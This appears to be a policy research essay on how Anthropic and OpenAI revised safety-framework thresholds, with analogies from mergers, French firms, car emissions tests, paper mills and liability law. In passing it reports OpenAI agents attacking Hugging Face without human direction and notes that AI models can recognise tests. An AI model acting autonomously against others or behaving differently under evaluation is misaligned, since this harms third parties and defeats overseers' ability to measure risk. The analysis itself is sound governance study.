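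This change lowered K and left T unchanged. Anthropic then applied the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed it, so it did not use the amendment to keep the model below the threshold. The less demanding standard may have made that cautious decision easier.

#### Version 3.0

The largest rewrite came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that governments were prioritizing competitiveness over safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. It cited a RAND report that concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

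Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The company considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

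Anthropic's reasons are consistent with both the pressure Karnofsky described and the formula. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, K is very large and a company will try hard to avoid a finding. Removing the automatic pause makes it easier for a company to be candid, but it also means that a candid finding no longer stops work.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but warmed to it as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought that honesty about this was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy already had an escape clause. In the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. But Williams and Freund feared that other companies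 would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

#### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 also replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The new threshold, the ability to compress two years of progress into one, matched the higher one.

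Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had called the lower threshold increasingly difficult to rule out. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a public case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. After the rewrite, a model could automate an entry-level researcher's whole job and still be below every threshold in the policy.

This is the most suspicious change in the record, although Anthropic hadn't been using the lower threshold to avoid work. It was already publishing sabotage risk reports for models it judged to be below that threshold, and version 3.0 made broader risk reports compulsory. But Anthropic gave up the duty to show that the risk was acceptable.

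Anthropic has since clarified the new threshold twice. In April it specified that the pace of AI progress must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. In July it specified that the pace must be double the normal one, not just double what it would be without AI tools. For example, if a normal year brings three times more computation and three times better algorithms, the overall improvement is ninefold, and two years' progress in one would be 81-fold. If progress without AI tools then slowed to threefold a year and the tools brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate, since ninefold is two years of threefold progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace would only be normal.

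Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace of progress suggests there is none. That purpose is coherent, but it makes the threshold late, because a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing it. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding duties. Duties would then rise gradually, in line with the formula.

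#### Cyberattacks and new weapons

In 2025 Anthropic planned to set a cyber threshold in a later version of its policy, but it dropped the plan in version 3.0 without ever setting one. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Two months after version 3.0, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

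The threshold for advanced weapons also became harder to cross. In 2025, a model would have crossed it by substantially helping a state's weapons program, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Under the policy as of July 2026, a model had to *substitute* for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic last revised this threshold on 26 May 2026, the month before it released Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern".

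Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert weapons teams would have made its rule-out finding much harder to defend. But the new policy also requires much less of Anthropic when a model crosses the threshold. The old policy required an ASL-4 Standard that Anthropic had never fully defined, while the new one requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses of the model, along with advice to policymakers. Anthropic therefore had less reason to move the threshold for the sake of this model.

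### OpenAI's amendments and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework reduced the number of dangers with thresholds by removing persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, and that the risks didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It introduced those criteria in the same document, so it excluded persuasion using a definition it had just chosen. Since then, OpenAI has had no threshold that a model could cross by being persuasive.

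The rewrite also split up an older category called model autonomy. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, but the ability to work alone for long periods and the ability to survive and replicate became research topics because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand those threats well enough. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, which is close to the first of these abilities. The rewrite did still require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or Critical in another category.

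The same version added the clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Fortune somewhat overstated this when it described the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI must meet the clause's conditions on disclosure, overall risk and staying more protective than the rival. It must also rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards and share information to prove that its own are stronger.

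The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from another. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless, so the least careful developer can largely determine how careful the others have to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could drop to 65 percent and still be more protective than the rival. If most attackers already use the rival's model, the added risk might look small.

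The requirement to announce a change would at least let outsiders see OpenAI use the clause. But OpenAI could reach the same result less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The clause's special conditions don't apply to that judgment.

Anthropic's commitments now start lower and rise if its rivals behave well. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. It will also delay if it is clearly in the lead. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying.

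### Gaming or honest revision

Calling an amendment documented gaming would require evidence of intent, such as an internal message proposing a new threshold so that a particular model could pass. No such evidence has come out for any of these changes. Gaming is plausible if a change helped the company clear a model that it was about to release or was struggling to show was below the threshold. An honest revision has a reason that would hold up even if no model were awaiting release, but it can still leave the public less protected.

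| Change | Effect | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, self-replication no longer a threshold, October 2024 | Fewer automatic safeguards | Probably honest |
| Anthropic, insider exclusion, May 2025 | Crossing costs less | Plausible gaming, mainly because of the timing |
| Anthropic, end of the pause commitment, February 2026 | Crossing costs much less | Honest about its motives, but weaker protection |
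| Anthropic, single AI research threshold, February 2026 | Threshold rises | Plausible gaming |
| Anthropic, end of the cyber assessment, February 2026 | No threshold to come | Unclear, since Anthropic gave no reason |
| Anthropic, new-weapons threshold, revised May 2026 | Threshold rises compared with 2025 | Plausible gaming, with a weaker motive |
| OpenAI, removal of persuasion, April 2025 | One danger has no threshold | Unclear |
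| OpenAI, clause on rivals, April 2025 | Crossing may cost less | An open concession to competition |

Only some of these changes let more models fall below the thresholds. The others loosen the requirements for models above them, which doesn't affect the requirements for models below and slightly reduces developers' incentive to have a model classed as below.

### Staying below a compute threshold

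Developers cannot rewrite compute thresholds set in law, and they can count a training run's operations far more precisely than they can measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, so a false claim to be below a compute threshold is harder to sustain. The bigger weakness of compute thresholds is that a very capable model can still fall below them.

Over time, better algorithms alone will bring equally capable models under a fixed compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. A threshold of 10^25 would cover today's model but miss the two later ones.

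Distillation is a faster way to build a capable model with less computation. A developer trains a large model and then uses its answers to train a small one, which can pick up much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. Whether the small model is below the threshold depends on which computation counts under the law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes computation spent on generating synthetic training data and on fine-tuning before release, which closes part of the loophole. This approach is harder to apply if the answers came from another company's model and the developer doesn't know how much computation they took.

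Training totals also exclude inference-time computation, the work a model does while answering, which set o3-pro apart from o3. A developer could improve a model's results on difficult problems by letting it think ten times longer, without adding to the training total.

Fine-tuning can also add ability with little computation. California's law counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one long run into stages. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company could use far less than that and still make the model much better at one dangerous task.

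The formula suggests that deliberate avoidance makes the most sense for developers just above the EU threshold, and very little for the leading developers. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could get below the threshold by using about 9 percent less compute, and customers might never notice. At 5 × 10^25, it would have to cut 80 percent.

There is no well-documented case of an AI developer shrinking a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Such a case would be hard to prove, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they use for training, and smaller runs save money anyway. A cluster of models just below a threshold would suggest avoidance, but there are too few large models to tell a cluster from coincidence.

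Company frameworks can cover models that compute thresholds miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as the AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not. A small but dangerous model could therefore fall outside the first and still be subject to the second. The Preparedness Framework exempts smaller or specialized versions of a model below the High threshold, which may leave a gap. OpenAI withdraws the exemption if it has reason to believe that the new version is significantly more capable, and a developer has to examine the new version's abilities to know that.

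## What firms in other industries do below regulatory thresholds

Economists have measured how firms in older industries behave near regulatory thresholds, in some cases by watching what happened when a government moved one.

### Mergers that no longer needed review

Since the late 1970s, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the antitrust agencies and wait for a review. In 2001 the government raised the minimum deal size for this requirement from $15 million to $50 million. Companies planning a $30 million deal no longer had to notify the agencies, but the law against mergers that harm competition still applied, and the agencies could still challenge the deal.

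*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares mergers before and after the change. The yearly averages below come from its online appendix (Wollmann, 2018).

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of deals that companies still had to report | 286 | 250 |
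| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Mergers that companies still had to report | 1,536 | 1,271 |

The agencies kept their power to investigate the newly exempt deals but used it more than 90 percent less often. Newly exempt and larger deals both became less common after the busy late 1990s, so the exemption didn't set off a general merger boom. But among newly exempt deals, mergers within the same industry, which can remove a competitor, rose sharply compared with other mergers, while larger deals showed no such change. Wollmann estimates that the exemption produced about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year, or a fifth of all newly exempt deals. The estimate is 235 without deals above $150 million and 241 without software companies.

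So the exemption seems to have caused deals that companies would not otherwise have attempted, as the "and so faster" part of the license claim predicts. That doesn't show that the deals did harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the exemption increased merger activity but objects that industry codes are usually far broader than the markets in which companies compete. Some of the extra deals may have been harmless mergers that companies had avoided for fear of a mistaken challenge. The agencies also blocked so few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 after, that the data can't show whether the change caused the drop.

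Wollmann's later paper on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism. Clinics compete locally, because patients need treatment several times a week, and on quality, because the government sets most prices. The paper examines about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report roughly half of them. When a reportable deal would have left a highly concentrated local market, the Federal Trade Commission made the companies sell clinics in close to 90 percent of cases. It almost never did so for exempt deals, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent.

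Dialysis is an unusual industry, so these results don't show how much harm small mergers do elsewhere. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the same change, also links it to a shift toward same-industry deals, but reports that goods-producing and service industries responded very differently.

Some companies also adjust the price of a deal to stay below the threshold. Wollmann could not test for this at the 2001 threshold of $50 million, because buyers like round numbers and 293 deals were worth exactly that amount. But the government now raises the threshold every year, usually to a less round number. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that an unusual number of deals between 2001 and 2019 fell just below the threshold, and that the cluster moved with it each year. They found no cluster in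 hotels and real estate, which are always exempt, or around the following year's threshold.

Acquisitions valued just below the regulatory threshold more often included earnouts, payments that depend on how the acquired business performs later. An earnout gives the buyer some discretion over the deal's reported value. The sellers accepted lower prices but more often received cash, and their chief executives more often kept a job. A company near a threshold can therefore move below it without changing what it buys, if it has some say in how the deal is valued.

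The comparison with AI is imperfect because a public model is much harder to overlook than a $30 million merger. Anyone with access can test it and publish the results. Models that a developer uses only internally are more like the exempt mergers, since outsiders may not know they exist.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow costlier procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees, followed by a sharp drop at 50. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees kept exactly that headcount for two years running, compared with 4 percent of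 firms at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

Garicano and colleagues used the distribution of firm sizes to estimate that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The estimated cost of reaching the threshold was small at first, about 21 percent of one average worker's annual pay for hiring the fiftieth employee, and it rose as the firm grew.

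But many of these firms may have had more employees than they reported. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt each firm's headcount from individual workers' payroll records, using the tax form's definition. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that understated their headcount jumped from about 50 percent to 70 percent once their real size reached 50. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to understate by one, firms with 51 by two, and so on, which honest counting errors would not produce.

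Employers risked little by misreporting their headcount on the tax form, since doing so carried no tax penalty. For most firms, that figure was also the only public measure of their size, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the *declared* headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the actual headcount reached 50. Firms that understated their size kept growing about as fast as the others.

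Garicano and colleagues also checked payroll data and found a less distinct jump. They still estimated similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on a general shortage of firms with more than 50 employees, not on the spike. The two teams still disagree about how much the duties hold firms back. The payroll comparison is more convincing about the spike, because it applies the same definition of size to the same firms. A cluster of firms below a threshold may therefore mean only that firms misreport their size.

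### Cars built for the rules

Japanese carmakers changed the cars themselves in response to fuel-economy thresholds. Japan's required fuel economy falls in steps as a car's weight rises, so a carmaker can sometimes get an easier target by adding a few kilograms. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars by weight into 10-kilogram groups, fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps, and counted how many more cars were at each step than the curve predicted.

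Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made 10 percent of models heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. The share of cars on the road could be higher or lower, because they counted models rather than sales. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rules. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road. Based on deaths in accidents, Ito and Sallee put the cost at roughly $1 billion a year.

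Firms don't respond to every threshold this way. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that US livestock farms stayed small to remain under milder federal rules. But they also cite a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms in polluted counties. The study found that firms moved to less regulated counties, but it found no evidence that they manipulated their size.

European exhaust tests are a closer match for AI evaluations, because the result depends on how someone runs the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new European cars in everyday driving emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide than their official figures in 2001 and about 42 percent more in 2015. In 2014 the group also reported that 15 modern diesel cars, driven on the road, emitted on average about seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides.

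Much of this gap arose legally, because the test involved gentle driving and carmakers could prepare the test vehicle in favorable ways. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had gone further and installed software that detected when a car was being tested and turned up the pollution controls. The official figures improved much faster than the cars' performance on the road. In 2017 the EU began to require road tests as well.

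AI models can also recognize tests, even if no engineer intends it. But carmakers had many years to learn one fixed test, while AI developers replace their evaluations every year or so as models become too capable for them. This makes it harder to design a model to do well on a particular test, but also harder for outsiders to compare results from year to year.

### When paperwork replaces judgment

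A firm can also formally meet every requirement while its staff stop thinking about the danger. In an AI company, this habit could lead staff to treat a finding that a model is below a capability threshold as permission to deploy it.

#### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the accident for the British government. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and Haddon-Cave found it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". It missed the danger that most probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel reaching a hot air duct.

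The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Because they already believed the aircraft was safe, they had little reason to search for evidence that it wasn't, and having an independent adviser did not fix the process.

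An AI developer could come to make the same assumption after many uneventful releases. But a single disaster can't show how often this happens, because investigators look hardest at the documents that failed. Anthropic's published doubts about its Mythos 5 finding also look quite different from a tick-box exercise. Haddon-Cave did find similar problems in a "significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, but he wanted to improve them rather than abolish them. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

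#### Symbolic compliance

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 organizations and traced the spread of equal-opportunity offices and antidiscrimination rules among them. Employers could point to these as proof of good faith whether or not they changed whom they hired and promoted. Edelman called such offices and rules symbolic structures, and others call the practice symbolic compliance.

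Employers' practices also shaped how judges understood the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated employers' policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

Frontier safety frameworks also began as companies' own practice and later became partly compulsory. But Edelman's survey measured how widely structures such as equal-opportunity offices spread, not whether discrimination fell, and an office that is partly for show may still help people. Showing that a framework was merely symbolic would require evidence that the company would have made the same decisions without it. The stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are evidence that the framework did affect decisions, at least at Anthropic in 2025.

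#### Credit ratings as regulatory licenses

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that credit ratings had stayed valuable even though they contained little information that wasn't already in market prices. From the 1970s, US regulators had written ratings into their rules, so a good rating from an approved agency allowed some institutions to buy a bond or to hold less capital against it. Partnoy called this a "regulatory license", which an agency could sell even if its opinions were poor.

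Kisgen and Strahan later tested the idea in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). In 2003 US regulators approved a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, which gave legal force to the ratings it was already publishing. Bond yields then fell by about 0.39 percentage points for a company that Dominion rated one notch higher than the other agencies did. The effect was larger near the line between investment-grade and riskier bonds, where the rules changed most.

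The financial crisis showed the harm that can follow when a rating serves as a license. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings' legal force was not the only cause, since bad models, a housing crash and the fact that issuers paid for the ratings also contributed.

The parallel with AI is only partial. An AI developer can sell a model without any rating, so a rule-out finding doesn't open a market as an investment-grade rating does. Rule-out findings would work much more like ratings if insurers, government buyers or courts began relying on them without checking them. Developers also issue these findings about their own models, while bond issuers at least have to hire someone else to rate them.

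#### Whether good conduct excuses bad conduct

In psychology, moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Ormiston and Wong tested it in *License to Ill* (2013), using archival data on 49 Fortune 500 firms. Firms with better records of social responsibility tended to treat employees, customers and others worse afterward. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a public show of being moral.

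If this held for AI, a company that publishes a framework might become less careful elsewhere, but the study gives the license claim very little support. It covered only 49 firms. With a sample that small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a study of this size will miss many modest effects and tend to exaggerate those it detects. The order of events also doesn't establish the cause, because a company that expects trouble may do good works first to protect its reputation. Finally, the study measured general good conduct rather than compliance with a threshold.

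### Paper mills far below their limits

American paper mills do almost the opposite. Each mill's permit limits how much pollution it may discharge into water. If mills treated the permit simply as permission, we would expect them to discharge close to the limit whenever that saved money.

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40 percent of the oxygen-consuming waste and about 30 percent of the suspended solids that their permits allowed, which economists call over-compliance. Only about 1 percent of the mills broke a limit in an average month.

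Mills aim below the limit partly because they can't control their discharges exactly. Treatment depends on living microbes, which react to temperature and acidity, and equipment sometimes fails. Suppose a mill's monthly discharge varies around its target in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the limit. To exceed the limit in only 1 percent of months, the mill has to aim 2.33 standard deviations below it, at about 53 percent of the limit. To exceed it in only one month in a thousand, the target has to be about 38 percent. A mill that fears a fine will choose the lower target, even though its discharge is usually legal at the higher one.

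Shimshack and Ward tested whether fines have this effect. State agencies had issued 39 relevant fines, averaging about $32,700. In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their discharges of oxygen-consuming waste by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent. Mills far below their limits also cut back, though usually by less than mills closer to their limits. The effect almost vanished when the researchers shuffled the fines at random among the mills.

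Mills had good reason to want a margin, because about half of the violations for oxygen-consuming waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half the limit. Mills treat this waste and solids in the same process, so efforts to avoid breaking the limit for oxygen-consuming waste seem to have reduced solids as well.

Fines explain some of the variation in discharges, but Shimshack and Ward don't try to explain why the average was so low. Mills may have bought equipment that cleans more than the law requires, or worried about their neighbors and customers. The limits still matter to mills that are below them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes earlier research which found that Swedish paper mills' average discharges depended on the level of the limit, even though the mills were well below it.

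Mills report their own discharges, which could make the results look better than they are. But employees who falsify a report risk prison, and the reported figures did not differ noticeably when inspectors were sampling the water.

Paper mills may be more compliant than other polluters. According to the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, 20.3 percent of about 46,000 facilities with individual discharge permits were in significant noncompliance in fiscal year 2018. That figure includes facilities that failed to submit reports and many small plants that Shimshack and Ward left out. So over-compliance is common among large mills under regular inspection, but not all permit holders over-comply.

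### Which pattern AI developers are likely to follow

The cases differ in who does the measuring, what consequences a bad or false result has, and what happens to a firm that crosses the threshold.

| Case | Who supplies the measurement | What deters a false or bad result | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | The merging companies | Law against manipulation, but very few investigations of small deals | More same-industry mergers, and a cluster of deals just below the line |
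| French employers | The employer, on a tax form | Almost nothing | Reported 49 employees when they had more |
| Japanese cars | Records of each model's weight | Weight is easy to check | Made real cars heavier |
| European cars | Laboratory tests on cars that the maker had prepared | Little checking on the road before 2015 | Did much better in the laboratory than on the road |
| US paper mills | The mill, with sampling by state inspectors | Fines, and prison for false reports | Stayed well below the limit |

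#### Who measures, and who checks

Whether someone can catch and penalize a false report seems to matter more than whether firms report on themselves. The French employers and the paper mills both reported on themselves, yet they behaved differently. The same French firms that understated their headcount on a form nobody checked gave a far more accurate count in their payroll records, where errors brought heavy fines.

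AI developers also measure themselves, and they usually decide what outside evaluators may see, whereas a mill has little say in what an inspector samples. A developer that wrongly places a model below a threshold risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit if someone gets hurt. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could alarm other developers, as a fine on one mill alarmed its neighbors, but the suit is about an accident rather than a mistaken finding that a model was below a threshold. On this condition, developers are closer to the French employers.

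#### Measurement noise

Noisy measurements made the mills more careful because they had to report a bad month and might be penalized for it. Noise makes a company less careful if the company can choose how to interpret an unclear result, as it can with many AI evaluations.

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a model was treated as dangerous if the company was uncertain whether it was, so noise in test results again counted against the company. Anthropic left itself a margin with Claude Opus 4, much as a cautious mill would. But Anthropic enforced the rule on itself, so it can remove the margin whenever it wants.

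#### The cost of crossing

Capability thresholds are more like the French threshold of fifty employees than a mill's legal limit. A French firm that hires a fiftieth employee takes on new duties but has done nothing wrong, and a developer may likewise cross a capability threshold and still release the model with more safeguards. Mills stay well below their limits because exceeding them is illegal. It is less clear why a developer would stay well below a threshold that it may cross.

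Firms try harder to avoid those duties when they cost more, as the threshold-avoidance model predicts, but even a small cost can be enough motive. The French burden was modest, and understating the headcount cost even less. The high cost of a pause could give an AI company a much stronger motive.

Developers also gain more from crossing a threshold than paper mills do, because customers pay for more capable models but not for extra pollution. A leading developer that avoids a threshold will therefore probably act more like the French employers than the Japanese carmakers.

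The mills' example applies better to safeguards than to capability. A developer can keep a margin by protecting a model more heavily than its test results require, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes done. Shimshack and Ward's results suggest that developers would widen these margins if regulators visibly punished those whose findings were wrong.

#### Too few developers to count

None of this shows that AI developers avoid thresholds, and too few of them have published frameworks for the usual statistical test to show whether they do. Kepler and colleagues studied nearly two decades of mergers, and Ito and Sallee had data on more than a thousand vehicle versions a year. METR found only twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025.

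With so few models, clusters often appear by chance. If we would normally expect two models just below a threshold, we would see four or more about one time in seven, even if nobody was avoiding the threshold. If we expected 200 and saw 400, chance would not plausibly explain the difference. Capability thresholds also have no common scale on which to plot the models.

Askenazy and colleagues' method is more promising because it compares two measurements of the same firm. Researchers could compare each developer's finding with an outside evaluator's result for the same model, and check whether the two disagree most often near a threshold. This comparison would still require dozens of models, each tested independently.

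## When the law protects a developer for following its framework

Companies don't have to report a US merger below the filing threshold, but being below it is no defense in court if the merger harms competition. A legislature can go further and create a safe harbor from liability or penalties. If a law did this for developers who publish capability thresholds and follow them, part of the claim that thresholds license deployment would be literally true. No state law on frontier models does this, though Illinois considered a bill in 2026 that would have.

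### How much protection compliance can buy

In most American injury cases, the question is whether the company took reasonable care. Courts generally accept compliance with a safety statute as evidence that it did, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Following industry custom is also evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they might have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not win simply by showing that its rivals used similar thresholds.

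American paper mills get more protection from their discharge permits. Under the "permit shield" in the Clean Water Act, a mill that complies with its permit counts as complying with most of the Act's limits on discharges, so neither the government nor a citizens' group can sue it for breaking them. In a 2001 case about a sewage plant in Maryland, an appeals court extended the shield to pollutants that a permit doesn't mention, as long as the holder had disclosed them and the permitting agency could reasonably have expected them. But the shield covers only claims under the Act. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed people in Vermont to sue a New York mill across Lake Champlain under New York's nuisance law.

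A strong shield is also hard to combine with an open-ended duty to prevent harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not use San Francisco's permit to hold the city responsible for the general quality of the water it discharged into, and had to tell the city what to do instead. One of the Court's reasons was that a city could otherwise follow every specific instruction and still face huge penalties, which would defeat the purpose of the shield.

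Whether federal approval protects the maker of a medical product from lawsuits depends heavily on the wording of the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for such devices. The Supreme Court held that a lawsuit over the design would impose such a requirement, so the patient could not sue on that ground. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost her forearm after an injection of an FDA-approved drug. Congress had written no similar bar for drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its label without waiting for permission.

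The depth of the government's review mattered too. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA had let a pacemaker onto the market after a review that found it "substantially equivalent" to an older device. That kind of review took about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full one. The Court let the patient sue because the FDA had checked only for this equivalence, and the older device may itself never have had a full review.

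The closest match for a below-threshold model is *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a motorboat. After a propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard, her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for selling it without a propeller guard. The company argued that it was protected because the Coast Guard had studied guards and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the Coast Guard had not decided that boats should go without guards. A framework that requires no extra safeguards below a threshold is an even weaker defense, because the developer wrote it rather than a regulator.

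### Three state laws without a shield

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework.

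| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| What large developers publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted annual audit |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
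| Can injured people sue under it? | No | No | No |
| Does compliance block other lawsuits? | No | No | No |

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to describe in its framework how it defines its thresholds, applies safeguards based on its tests, and reviews those tests and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the law does not forbid releasing a model above them or give permission to release one below them.

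California's legislators also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. They added that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, so they were not vouching for models below their own compute threshold. Each of the three laws adds to the duties in other laws and leaves existing legal remedies in place. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully, satisfy the attorney general and still lose a negligence suit.

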